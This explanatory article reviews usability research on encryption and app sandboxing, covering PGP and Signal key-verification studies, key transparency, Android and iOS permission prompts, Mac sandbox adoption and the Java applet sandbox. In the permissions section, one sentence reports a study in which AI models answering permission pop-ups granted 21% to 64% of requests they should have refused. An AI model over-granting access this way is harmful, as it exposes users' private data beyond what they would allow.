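A passkey connects one person to one company, and software at both ends manages the keys. Private messages between two people also need keys at both ends, but for years users had to manage them by hand. End-to-end encryption allows only the people communicating, and not the service between them, to read the messages. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts email, offered it in the 1990s but never spread far beyond technical users. WhatsApp gave it to more than a billion people in 2016.

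Researchers have tested both kinds of software in laboratories, where they can observe the people who fail. Sign-in logs mostly omit these people. The tests were small and many participants were students, so the success rates are rough, but the tests are better evidence of which step people fail at.

### What PGP asks of two people

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben one signed and encrypted email.

1. Ana and Ben each install PGP, generate a key pair and choose a passphrase to protect the private key.
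2. Each of them publishes the public key, either by emailing it or by uploading it to a key server, which is a public database of keys.
3. Ana gets Ben's public key, and Ben gets Ana's.
4. Each checks that the key really belongs to the other. They can phone each other and read out the key's fingerprint, a short code that the software calculates from it. Otherwise they can rely on signatures that other people have added to the key to vouch for it.
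5. Ana encrypts the message with Ben's public key and signs it with her own private key.
6. Ben decrypts it with his private key and checks the signature with Ana's public key.

Ana and Ben also have to back up their private keys, because nobody can recover a lost key or read the messages that depended on it. Ana cannot encrypt a message to Ben until he has made a key pair. The number of checks also grows with the size of the group. In a group of six, each person has to check five keys, which makes 30 checks in total. On the web, certificate authorities check keys for everyone.

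PGP had no central authority, so its users vouched for each other's keys. Version 5.0 gave each key a "validity" rating, for how likely it was to belong to the person named on it, and a "trust" rating, for how far to rely on that person's signatures on other keys. The program worked out validity from the signatures automatically. Whitten and Tygar wrote in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999) that users could easily miss this unless they read the manual very carefully.

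### The 1999 test of PGP 5.0

Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because it had a good interface by the standards of ordinary software. They asked each of 12 participants to play the coordinator of a political campaign and send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in signed, encrypted email. All 12 were experienced with email, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. They had 90 minutes, the manuals and a short lesson on the email program. A researcher played the colleagues and answered the participants' messages.

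Four participants sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message, and two of them needed fairly explicit hints. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two of the three noticed immediately, but the third seemed to think the program had encrypted the message automatically.

Most of the trouble came from the keys. Of the 11 who worked out how to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the result. Another generated a key pair for each colleague. One of the four who succeeded spent 25 minutes trying to decrypt a reply, without success. Eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys, but only three worried about whether the keys were genuine, and none of the three used PGP's ratings to decide.

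### The 2015 test of Mailvelope

*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. The study recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the two friends in each pair in separate rooms. One had to send tax details to the other, who had to send back an encrypted confirmation code.

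Only one pair finished, taking the full 45 minutes, and one of its members had already learned about public key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own key, a mistake that was also common in 1999. One participant sent a friend his private key along with its password, which gave away the secret that the system depends on. In two pairs, the recipient never realised they had to install something to read the message.

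Participants gave Mailvelope a "poor" score of 34.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. One said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

The samples are too small to show whether Mailvelope was harder to use than PGP 5.0. Four successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate of about 10% to 65%, and one out of ten with a rate up to about 45%. The repeated mistake is more informative because it appeared with two different interfaces built 16 years apart.

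### Interface or key model

Whitten and Tygar blamed interface design. They argued that security software needs its own design methods, because security is rarely the user's main goal and a secret exposed even briefly may be permanently compromised. They suggested different icons for public and private keys, clearer warnings and a simpler main screen.

Simson Garfinkel, another researcher in usable security, blamed the key certification model, which made ordinary people responsible for finding keys and deciding whose they were. In 2005 Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested an alternative called key continuity management. The email program creates keys automatically, remembers each correspondent's first key and warns the user if that key changes.

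Later evidence favours Garfinkel's explanation. PGP 9, which researchers tested in 2006, and Mailvelope had new interfaces but required people to manage keys, which they still could not do. Whitten and Tygar's own results also support this explanation, since a clearer icon would not have helped someone who didn't know that the recipient needed a key.

The test of PGP 9 also revealed a new problem. The program now encrypted and decrypted messages with so little visible sign that people were unsure whether a message had been encrypted. Some researchers therefore doubted that encryption should be invisible, while others thought it had to be.

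*Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested this with two versions of Private WebMail, an add-on for Gmail. Both managed the encryption keys for the user. In the automatic version, one click encrypted the message and sent it. In the manual version, the first click turned the message into visibly scrambled text, and the participant then had to click "Send". The researchers randomly assigned 27 people to the automatic version and 24 to the manual one.

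The two versions performed similarly well. Usability scores were 79.1 for automatic encryption and 81.1 for manual, and 85% and 83% of participants, respectively, correctly identified who could read an encrypted message. Across both versions, people sent sensitive information unencrypted in only six of 306 tasks. Encryption can therefore be easy to use without being invisible. The experiment provides weaker evidence about mistakes and understanding, because Ruoti and colleagues calculated that detecting a ten-point difference in either would have required 774 participants.

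Encryption in the automatic version was also partly visible to users. The researchers added an artificial delay of 1.5 seconds per recipient because users of an earlier version had distrusted encryption that seemed to take no time.

Private WebMail's overall score of 80 was more than twice Mailvelope's. Largely the same team tested both tools, mostly on students. Automatic keys probably explain much of the gap, but Private WebMail also had step-by-step tutorials, and its participants exchanged email with a researcher who knew what to do. The improvement also reduced security, because Private WebMail's users had to trust a key server. The Mailvelope paper acknowledges that such schemes are less secure than traditional PGP.

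Automatic keys did not prevent every leak, because Private WebMail encrypted a message only if the sender switched encryption on. As many as six of the 51 participants, or 12%, sent something sensitive unencrypted. An app that encrypts everything by default prevents that mistake.

### How messaging apps took over the keys

Signal, a free messaging app, removed nearly all the tasks that PGP's users had failed at. *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, a July 2016 paper by Schröder, Huber and colleagues, describes the setup. A new user installs the app and confirms a phone number with a code sent by text message. The phone then generates a long-term "identity" key pair and 100 single-use key pairs, uploads the public keys to Signal's server, and keeps the private keys.

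When Ana first writes to Ben, her app gets Ben's identity key and one of his single-use keys from the server. It combines them with Ana's own keys to calculate a shared secret, which Ben's app can also calculate when it next connects. The server needs a stock of Ben's keys because his phone may be off when Ana sends the message. The app encrypts each message with a new key, so an attacker who obtains one message key cannot use it to read the rest of the conversation.

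The messaging service therefore distributes the keys and identifies users by phone number instead of the name on a PGP key, and the app encrypts messages automatically. Apple's iMessage works in much the same way, but it identifies users by phone number or email address, and Apple runs the directory. Whitten and Tygar had already written in 1999 that automation might secure a communications channel, even though it could not decide which files a user wanted to share.

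WhatsApp began to adopt Signal's protocol in November 2014 and completed the change in April 2016. Its users got the protection through ordinary updates to an app they already had. *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, a 2017 interview study, suggests that this mattered as much as the simple interface. Interviewees avoided secure apps mainly because their friends didn't use them, but also because of poor call quality. Even with a better version of PGP, both correspondents would still have had to be persuaded to install it.

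Facebook Messenger took longer. In October 2016 it added encrypted "Secret Conversations", which users had to start from a menu. Its owner, Meta, announced in 2023 that it was making encryption the default. In April 2026, the steering committee of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), an alliance that campaigns for encryption, described the work on Messenger as still in progress.

### The check that most people skip

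Signal and WhatsApp users no longer have to check keys, but the danger that PGP's fourth step guarded against remains. A dishonest or hacked service could give Ana a false key in place of Ben's. It could then decrypt and read Ana's messages, encrypt them again with Ben's real key and pass them on without either of them noticing.

Signal and WhatsApp let users detect a substituted key by comparing a 60-digit code, which Signal calls a safety number and WhatsApp calls a security code. Half of the digits come from each person's key. If both phones show the same code, nobody has substituted a key. Two people in the same room can scan a QR code instead.

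Schröder and colleagues simulated such an attack on 28 computer science students who were using Signal. The app did not deliver messages and displayed a warning that the other person's key had changed. Everybody noticed that something was wrong, but only seven compared the keys correctly. Eight never found the page that displayed the keys, and that page had no instructions. Thirteen of the 21 who failed believed they had succeeded. Six of these thought they had checked the new key by accepting it, which is what an attacker would have wanted.

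In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to make sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read their messages. Each pair tried WhatsApp, Viber and Messenger. The first 12 pairs completed the key check in 14% of attempts. In most of the other attempts, they listened for a familiar voice, looked at each other on video or asked questions that only a friend could answer. These are sensible ways to recognise a friend, but they don't show whether the service is reading the conversation it relays.

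Another 24 pairs first read six slides explaining that each person has a "key" and that both friends should see the same one. They succeeded in 79% of attempts, but finding and completing the check took about 11 minutes on average. Viber had the highest success rate, at 96%, probably because it makes users call each other and displays the key during the call. USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) withdraws a claim that some apps' checks were quicker to find than others. Many pairs also sent the key through the app they were checking, where an attacker controlling the conversation could alter it.

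Comparing the digits is difficult even for people who have found them. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, showed 162 online workers pairs of numbers side by side. Some pairs were identical, some were completely different, and some differed in only one block of five digits. Participants wrongly accepted 13.2% of the nearly matching pairs when the numbers had 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60. Of the 54 people with 60-digit numbers, 17 missed all four differences they were shown.

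| Study | Participants | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | 28 students | Compare keys in Signal during an attack | 25% of people |
| Vaziripour and colleagues, first phase | 12 pairs | Find and complete the check, with no mention of keys | 14% of attempts |
| Vaziripour and colleagues, second phase | 24 pairs | The same, after an explanation of keys | 79% of attempts |
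| Turner and colleagues | 54 online workers | Notice one changed block in 60 digits | 56.5% of attempts |

The 43.5% error rate exaggerates the practical danger. An attacker would have to try about 2^95 possibilities to produce such a close match, which would take over a billion years at a trillion a second. An ordinary false key changes about half of the number and is much easier to spot. Still, 22 of the 184 people who finished the experiment got at least one of the completely different pairs wrong. Turner and colleagues excluded them for inattention, but some real users would be just as inattentive.

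In other respects the tests make people look more careful than they are, because every participant had a reason to check something. Hardly anyone seems to check outside the laboratory. Turner and colleagues cite an inquiry at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, where staff could not recall anyone ever checking the key of a server they logged in to.

Better design helps willing users complete the authentication check. In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues added a prominent reminder to Signal and simplified the steps. About 90% of participants then completed the check, compared with 30% in the ordinary app. But the app had become popular by removing this task, and a reminder in every conversation would bring it back.

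For most people, skipping the check is reasonable by Herley's inequality. If a victim would lose ten hours to an attack, spending 11 minutes checking each contact is worthwhile only if more than 1.8% of those conversations would otherwise be attacked. As of 2021, nobody was known to have subverted the key server of a widely used messaging app. An attack would do more harm to a journalist whose source could go to prison, so the check may be worthwhile for them even if attacks are rarer.

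A few careful users can also protect the others, because the service's operator does not know in advance who will check. If people properly check one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who intercepts 1,000 conversations at random has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, chance of intercepting at least one that is checked. An attacker who intercepts only ten has a 1% chance. Occasional checks therefore discourage mass surveillance but offer little protection against an attack on a few chosen people.

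### Key transparency

Key transparency uses software to do most of the key checking. It resembles the public logs that record website certificates. CONIKS, a 2015 research design, showed how it could work for messages.

1. The service calculates a hash of every user's entry in the directory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash is left that depends on the whole directory.
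2. It publishes this final hash at regular intervals.
3. When Ana's app asks for Ben's key, the service also sends the few hashes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches, the key is in the published directory.
4. Ben's app regularly looks up Ben's own entry and warns him if it contains a key that none of his devices made.
5. Outside auditors, or the apps themselves, compare the published hashes to make sure that the service is not showing Ana one directory and Ben another.

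For a service with two billion users, the proof in the third step needs only about 31 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte, so a phone can check it without noticeable delay.

Key transparency detects a false key but does not prevent the service from issuing one. Ben may see the warning after the attacker has read some messages, and he still has to understand it. Key transparency also needs independent auditors, since a service that audits itself could hide a second directory. WhatsApp announced such a directory in 2023. Apple added a similar check to iMessage the same year, but users have to turn it on, so it will mostly protect people who already know about the risk.

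### Lost phones, extra devices and backups

When someone loses a phone or reinstalls the app, the new installation makes a new identity key, and the app may warn their contacts that the key has changed. An attack can trigger the same warning, but since nearly all key changes are harmless, people learn to ignore the warning. Losing a private key was worse for PGP users, because they could no longer read their old email.

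The phone number is a weak point too. Anyone who intercepts the text message with the confirmation code may be able to register as the number's owner, and attackers have broken into Telegram accounts this way. They don't need to break the encryption, because the service treats them as the real user with a new phone.

People also expect their messages to appear on a laptop and a tablet. If each device has its own keys, the sender's app has to encrypt a separate copy for each one. When two people have three devices each, a message between them needs five copies, three for the recipient's devices and two for the sender's other devices. The apps do this without users noticing, but each extra device is another place from which someone could steal messages, and a dishonest operator of the key directory could add a fake device to a user's account.

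Backups are harder, because a copy that the provider can read undoes the encryption. If only the owner holds the key, the provider cannot restore the backup for somebody who has lost both the phone and the recovery code. Apple lets users choose. By default, a phone's iCloud backup includes a key that lets Apple read the stored messages. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys on the user's devices, so Apple cannot hand over the contents even under a warrant.

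### Law enforcement, moderation and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

End-to-end encryption also has drawbacks for people outside the conversation. A service that cannot read messages cannot scan them for fraud or images of child abuse, although recipients can still report what they receive. Police forces say encryption hampers investigations of serious crime. In 2021 Apple proposed checking images on the phone before encrypting them, but it shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

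Governments have also sought access to encrypted messages through the provider. In a 2018 essay, two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a provider could quietly add an extra participant to a suspect's conversation. This would leave the encryption intact but exploit the provider's control of the key directory, which also spares users the key management that PGP required. Key transparency is meant to expose such additions.

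In January 2025 the British government issued Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to change its services so that the authorities can access data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the order covered encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. In February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain. New users could no longer turn it on, and existing users were given a period to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Messages between iPhones remained end-to-end encrypted, but British users lost the ability to encrypt their full iCloud backups in the same way.

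Later in 2025 the government issued a second order, reportedly limited to British users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said it was no better. In August 2026 the campaign group Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal that hears such cases had told it about a second complaint by Apple. The details of Apple's argument are not public. British users did nothing to cause the loss of the setting, and a better design could not have prevented it.

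Meta withdrew encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026 because, Meta said to 9to5Google, "very few people were opting in". EFF points out that turning it on took four steps that few users knew about, and Sifaoui (2026) adds in *Built to fail* that Meta had offered it only in some regions. Both argue that low use was a predictable result of this design.

The comparison with WhatsApp supports them, since the same company encrypts everyone's messages there by default. It does not prove that Instagram's users wanted encryption, because WhatsApp's users never had to choose it. In the Private WebMail experiment, every participant wanted to encrypt sensitive email, but more than half did not want to encrypt all of it. People with those preferences would need to remember the setting whenever a message was sensitive, and some users of PGP and Private WebMail had forgotten to encrypt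 sensitive messages.

Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* reports that Meta advised Instagram users who wanted encryption to move to WhatsApp. This works only if the people they write to move too. Messenger's group chats still lacked end-to-end encryption when Instagram's encryption ended.

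## Studies of phone users and the app sandbox they do not see

End-to-end encryption protects a message until the messaging app on the recipient's phone decrypts it. On a traditional desktop, any other program the recipient runs could then read it. Android and iOS prevent this by running every app in its own sandbox. Users do not set up the sandbox and have no setting to turn it off. They do see permission prompts, such as when an app requests access to the camera or contact list. Since 2011, researchers have been testing how people handle these prompts, and the results give phone makers good reason to show as few as possible.

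### How a phone keeps apps apart

Unix-like operating systems give each user of a shared computer a separate user ID, and the kernel, or core of the system, stops users from opening each other's private files. Android applies this old mechanism to apps. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, every app gets its own user ID and process, so the kernel treats a game and a banking app like two people with separate accounts. The game cannot read the banking app's files or dial a number without permission. An attacker generally has to defeat the kernel to break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone.

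iOS also gives each app private storage. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a home directory for each app, which the system assigns at random during installation. An app that needs anything else has to go through a service that the system provides, and the service decides what to hand over.

A photo sent to a friend on a recent Android phone crosses the boundary twice:

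1. The user presses the shutter in the camera app, which already has permission to use the camera.
2. The camera app saves the picture through MediaStore, the system's shared collection of photos, video and audio. The picture has now left the camera app's control.
3. The user opens a messaging app and taps the button for attaching a photo. The messaging app cannot look inside the camera app's storage, so it asks the system to display a photo picker.
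4. The picker runs outside the messaging app, which therefore cannot see the pictures the user scrolls past. The user taps one, and the system gives the messaging app access to that picture only.
5. The messaging app encrypts the picture and sends it.

The user chose a picture and a friend, as they would have done without a sandbox. The sandbox does not control what the app then does with the picture, so a dishonest app could keep it or send a copy to somebody else.

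If an app requests access to the whole photo collection, the user gets a prompt. Even a user who allows every request keeps some protection, because no ordinary prompt gives one app access to another's private files. Allowing the wrong requests exposes shared data, such as photos, contacts and location.

### Permission lists that few people read

Before version 6.0, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others, who installed apps on their own phones while researchers watched. The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security until late in the session.

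In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers could assess the attention of 24 people in person, and four of them (about 17%) looked at the permissions. Ten others knew about the list but ignored it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. The in-person group is too small for a precise estimate (its confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%), but its result agrees with the survey's, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

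Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions each about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, though, and 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice. Some of the wording was also misleading. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it could place calls. The researchers had misjudged one question too. They discovered later that any Android app in 2011 could view and edit the photo library without permission.

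Habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times, explains some of the inattention. Three of the ten people who ignored the list said they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she stopped caring. About 90% of apps displayed at least one permission warning, so the list did little to help users tell a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

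Five of the 25 people interviewed could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions an app requested. Since 22 of the 25 read other users' reviews when choosing an app, Felt and colleagues suggested that the few who paid attention to permissions could protect everyone else by mentioning them in reviews.

### A week of permission requests

Apps use their permissions too often for a phone to ask the user every time, although asking at the moment of use would give people more context. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a permission. In one week the phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came from apps that gave the user no sign they were running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

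Most of these requests were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. But apps obtained location data, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds. Answering a prompt for each of these, at three seconds per prompt, would take more than four hours a day.

When participants returned the phones, the researchers showed them screenshots from the week, told them what an app had been accessing at that moment and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of the 423 they reviewed, or 35%. They thought the app did not need the data to function in 53% of those refusals and considered the data too private in 32%.

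The researchers deliberately sampled a variety of apps and permissions, so the 35% is not the share of all requests that people would refuse. Participants also lost nothing by refusing. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier system that withheld data from apps or gave them false data, which broke a third of the apps tested. People might refuse less often if refusing stopped their weather app from working.

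The study also found a problem with asking for permission only the first time an app requests access to something, as iOS already did and Android was about to. A user may reasonably let a map app have their location while looking at the map, but that answer also covers requests the app makes at night with the screen off. The phones displayed Android's satellite-location icon for only 0.04% of location requests, so participants had almost no chance of noticing the others.

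### Prompts at the moment of use

Android 6.0 began asking users for permissions when an app first needed them instead of at installation. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests. This rate does not show whether people chose well, because they may have tapped "Allow" out of habit or most of the requests may have been reasonable.

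A larger study gives some evidence that people do think about permission requests. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries made on their own phones over 30 days. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. About 29% of those who called themselves sensitive about privacy still refused few requests, and this group tended to predict more accurately what apps would ask for. Some people who allow nearly everything may therefore understand what they are allowing. However, the most private people would not have taken part, because participants had to let a research app monitor their phones for a month.

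Users refused 15.4% of permission requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one. Cao and colleagues found that the association remained after they allowed for country, attitudes and other factors, though they did not assign explanations at random. The developer who wants the data writes the explanation, and Cao and colleagues cite an earlier survey of about 83,000 apps in which many explanations stated the purpose incorrectly. *SCOPE* (2026) found gaps in the transparency of explanations across 600 apps. Permission prompts are therefore a weak defence against a dishonest developer, because users agree more readily after reading the developer's own explanation.

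What a permission allows, and how the user sees it, can also change after it is granted. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examines how Android's permission groups can give an app further abilities without asking the user again, so the app can do more than people think they approved. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 31 smartphone users in China up to four times between 2014 and 2023. At first the participants treated prompts as requirements of the task, so they expected a photo app to need their photos. Targeted advertisements later made them wary, and they began to see the permissions they had granted years before as the start of the tracking. By the end, many had concluded that refusing individual requests made little difference. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' acquaintances, so it cannot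 represent the country, but repeated interviews can reveal a change of mind that a single survey would miss.

Letting software answer permission requests instead of users does not necessarily improve the decisions. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), four AI models answering phone-style pop-ups granted between 21% and 64% of the requests they should have refused.

### Taking permission from what the user is already doing

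The photo picker avoids most of these problems because users don't have to answer a separate security question. Ka-Ping Yee, a usable security researcher, argued for such designs in a 2004 article, *Aligning Security and Usability*. Yee contrasted security by admonition, in which the computer interrupts people with warnings, with security by designation, in which pointing at something also authorizes its use. Somebody who picks a file in an "Open" window has already indicated which file the program should have, so a further prompt would be redundant.

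With a share sheet, the user starts from the photo instead of the app, taps "Share" and chooses the messaging app from a list that the system displays. As with the picker, the user selects one item and one recipient, and the system gives the receiving app access to that item alone.

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the principle from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. In their design, an app leaves space for a camera button that belongs to the system, called an access control gadget, instead of drawing its own. When the user presses the gadget, the system lets the app take a picture, and an app cannot fake the press.

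A hostile app might still try to trick people into pressing the button, for example by covering it with a different label or making it appear under a finger about to tap. The system therefore activates the gadget only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. Roesner and colleagues describe a trick this does not stop, a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. Developers also lose some control over the gadget's appearance, although the researchers judged that a limited choice of colours and sizes would suit 73% of the existing buttons they examined.

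The design matches what many people already believe. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app could not use the camera or send a text until they pressed the relevant button. Most knew that an app could get their location without a button press but thought it should need one. In an earlier survey of 139 people, more than 40% wrongly thought that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted.

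The researchers went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps to see how many could work this way. In 91 of them, the user's actions directly triggered every use of a protected resource that the app's main purpose required. Scheduled access, for tasks such as updating a weather forecast, would cover three more, and one more could embed another app's display instead of reading its data. Only five needed permanent access, for jobs such as scanning incoming text messages.

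These results don't necessarily conflict with the 75% of requests that Wijesekera's phones logged from invisible apps. Roesner's team counted what apps needed for their main purpose, while Wijesekera's team counted what apps did, including the constant connection checks. Roesner's team also excluded uses such as advertising. A free app might work well without a user's location but earn less, so its developer would bear part of the cost of the stricter design.

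Background access remains hard to handle because the user takes no action from which to infer permission. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends dropping separate prompts for resources that apps use mostly in response to the user, and asking separately about background use.

### Old software, one store and the Mac

A common explanation for the success of phone sandboxes is that phones had no old software to support and one store to enforce the rules. The Mac is a good test of this explanation because it had decades of existing programs and developers could distribute apps outside Apple's store. In June 2012, Apple made sandboxing compulsory, but only for apps in its store.

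Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (*State of the Sandbox*, 2019) downloaded 8,366 free apps from the Mac App Store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They launched each app and used the operating system to check whether it was running in a sandbox. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova (*R+R*, 2024) repeated the test and added open-source apps.

| Source of apps | Sandboxed, 2019 study | Sandboxed, 2024 study |
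|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open-source collections | Not covered | 17.8% |

Different kinds of developer may choose different outlets, so the most useful evidence comes from apps that appeared in both the Mac App Store and MacUpdate. Blochberger's team found 173. Of the 147 with a sandboxed store version, 94 had no sandbox in the MacUpdate version. Their developers had already sandboxed the app for the store but left the sandbox out where nobody required it. Some of the MacUpdate copies may have been outdated, or may have had features that the sandbox forbids. Even so, Blochberger's team has good grounds for naming Apple's enforcement as the main reason that Mac apps use the sandbox.

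The rise on MacUpdate is uncertain because the two samples may not be comparable. Pastukhova and colleagues started with more than 7,000 listings but could determine the sandbox status of only 564 apps, since many would not launch.

Old software mattered on the Mac too. Nearly all the unsandboxed apps in the store in 2019 predated the sandboxing rule, and Apple seems to have tolerated updates to them. Phones started with less old software to preserve, but Android accumulated its own as it tightened its sandbox, and phone makers still had to introduce restrictions gradually. When Android 10 stopped apps from browsing shared folders directly, developers could opt out temporarily, and apps written for earlier versions kept the old behaviour by default.

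The single store is a weaker part of the explanation. Android allowed other stores from early on, and Google did not review apps in 2011, yet the kernel sandboxed every app wherever it came from. On iPhones in the EU, where people can install apps from outside Apple's store, the sandbox still applies to all third-party apps. The decisive difference is that phone operating systems impose the sandbox, while the Mac applies it only to apps that declare it. The Mac's method was also more fragile. Six store apps ran outside the sandbox because the code that set it up mishandled an invisible marker at the start of their settings files. Apple has since fixed the bug.

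### Function that the sandbox takes away

The sandbox most limits programs that work across many files. A text editor that can open only the documents its user picks cannot search a whole disk, and a backup program is of little use if it can read only its own files. Mac apps can use an "Open" window that runs outside the sandbox, as the photo picker does on a phone. About 45% of the sandboxed apps in the 2019 study could read and change files chosen this way. Choosing a folder gives the app access to most of what is in it. An app can also store a "security-scoped bookmark", which spares the user from choosing again next time but lets the app keep its access.

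Automation between apps is harder to fit into a sandbox, because isolation is meant to stop one app from controlling another. Permission to script other apps was the exception Mac developers requested most often, appearing in 3.2% of sandboxed apps in 2019 and 3.8% in 2024. Developers whose products depend on automation could stay out of the store, so these low figures do not mean that few people want it. Headlines in *Posts Tagged "Sandboxing"*, a Mac developer's blog index, record the text editor BBEdit's return to the store in 2019, along with complaints that year about inconsistent reviews of folder access and a rejection for opening the folder that holds an app's scripts.

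On phones, the same limits affect apps that replace part of the system. In Roesner's sample, some replacement home screens showed the owner's calendar or text messages, and some calling apps intercepted outgoing calls to send them over the internet. An action-based system would have to refuse these apps, give them permanent access or let them embed another app's display, with less control over how that display looks.

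Most phone owners probably never miss these functions, though no study here measured this. People who want to connect several apps notice the sandbox much more often than people who occasionally send a photo.

### Protection for users or control for the owner

The company that writes the sandbox's policy also sells its own apps and often runs the store, so developers have reason to ask who benefits from a restriction. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* presents the App Store as a protection. The document says that outside the EU, every app must come from the store, be made by an identified developer, and pass automated and human review.

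Review can address a danger that isolation cannot. A messaging app with permission to read contacts can upload the entire list, and the sandbox will not stop it because the user granted that access. A reviewer might notice, but Blochberger's team cites several studies in which malicious apps passed Apple's review. Android isolates apps without a compulsory store, so the need for isolation alone does not justify Apple's store requirement. Apple needs to defend it by what review catches.

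Another reason for suspicion is that platform owners exempt their own apps. On the Mac in 2019, only Apple's apps used "private entitlements", undocumented permissions that can include access to the database of users' answers to prompts. Apple has at times made exceptions for others. In 2017 the researcher Will Strafach discovered that Uber's iPhone app had one of these permissions. An operating system's maker may have sound reasons to trust its own code more than other developers' code, but a competitor that cannot get the same access loses a feature, and its users cannot tell whether security required the loss.

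## The historical record of the Java applet sandbox

Sun Microsystems sandboxed programs on web pages more than a decade before phone makers did much the same for every app. Its Java language, released in 1995, let a page include an applet, a small program that the browser downloaded and ran. Applets made Java famous, but browser makers later stopped supporting them, and Java's developers removed them from the current version of the language in 2026. The evidence about why they disappeared comes from papers, announcements and release documents, mostly by people who built Java or looked for ways to break it.

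### What the sandbox allowed

Web pages in the mid-1990s did little besides show text and pictures. Applets added games, business programs and other interactive features, according to *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Inside Java, 2025), an article by the Java team at Oracle, which now owns Java. In *Java Security Status Update*, Gong (1997) counted 83,202 web pages running Java by October 1996.

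An applet arrived as bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary processor. The Java virtual machine, a program that imitated this processor but not a whole computer, carried out the instructions, so the same applet could run on different kinds of computer. Sun's description of its first Java browser, *HotJava(tm)*, explains that a verifier checked the bytecode before it ran. An applet could not, for example, make up a memory address and read what was there.

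Java's built-in libraries called the Security Manager to check whether a program was allowed to open a file or a network connection. The Security Manager gave programs installed on the computer full access. In Netscape, the leading browser, it blocked applets from all local files and let them connect only to the server they came from. Without the network rule, an applet on an office computer could have attacked other machines behind the company's firewall.

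The Java sandbox ran trusted and untrusted code in the same process, whereas site isolation later gave each website its own. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) showed why separate processes looked impractical. On the test machine, a call between processes took 230 microseconds, compared with 0.2 microseconds for a call within one. Java programs crossed between trusted and untrusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time, so separate processes would have made them seven to nine times slower. Software checks were fast, but a mistake in any of them could let an applet escape the sandbox.

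### A word processor that cannot save

If a company offered a word processor as an applet, a visitor could type a letter but not save it to their own disk. When the visitor clicked "Save", the applet would call Java's file library, which would check with the Security Manager, which would block the write. The applet could send the letter back to the company's server, but it could not open a letter already on the visitor's disk. Wallach and colleagues concluded that nobody could write a replacement for an ordinary word processor under these rules, and reported that many developers found them too inflexible for "real" applications.

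HotJava was less strict than Netscape and usually asked the user whether an applet could access a file. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) warned that if the same applet kept asking, people would turn the protection off or click "Okay" every time without reading. Phone users later tended to accept Android's permission lists without reading them.

Dean and colleagues proposed a trusted "File Save" window that belonged to the system instead of the applet. The user would choose a file, and the applet would get access to that file alone, as with a phone's photo picker. Java's next two versions instead mainly based an applet's access on who had vouched for it.

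### Signed applets and stack inspection

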